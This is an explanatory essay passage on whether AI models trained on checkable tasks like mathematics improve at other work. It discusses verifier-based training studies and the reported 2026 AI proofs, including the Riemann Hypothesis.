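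The opposing view is that ability stays uneven, with models stronger on tasks that have checkers, as Wei's "verifier's law" would predict. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) state as background, without measuring it, that recent progress has been "sharply concentrated" in domains with a cheap, sound verifier. The controlled studies support this view better, since models trained on mathematics scored close to zero on zebra puzzles and fell well behind chat-trained models on open-ended requests.

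A program can check zebra puzzles perfectly, but the mathematics-trained models failed at them for lack of practice, so having a checker isn't enough unless somebody uses it in training. Yin and colleagues' chat results show that a model can also improve without any checker. Checkers determine which tasks models can practise at scale with a reliable reward.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as transfer. Gains on mathematics and easy programming are weak evidence of a new general skill, because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards. Gains on unfamiliar tasks are stronger evidence, but they are smaller and less consistent. A better test would compare tasks that are equally common in a model's training text, only some of which have checkers. Mathematics and code are both common in that text and easy to check, so studies that rely on them can't show whether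 gains come from the checkers or from the model's earlier exposure to similar material.

### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November followed half a year of rapid progress in mathematics. Understanding AI lists OpenAI's solutions to the Erdős unit distance problem in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and 706 more results it released together in October. Few people had expected this pace. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

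AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann Hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If solving it takes general intelligence, a system that helps solve it should soon be highly capable in other areas. *Understanding AI* also describes the opposite possibility, that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

Both sides would expect these results, which show how far AI can go in a field with good checkers. The results don't test whether training carries over to other work, because proving theorems is close to what provers practise in training. Lean also helped after training by letting people trust the finished proof within a day. Wedding planning has no such program to reject a bad seating plan, so a model could do worse at it even if its underlying ability were just as good.

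Understanding AI suggests that proving the Riemann Hypothesis resembles some of the mathematical work that makes AI models more capable. If so, progress in mathematics could speed up AI research and eventually improve models at other work, even if training on proofs doesn't directly help with that work.
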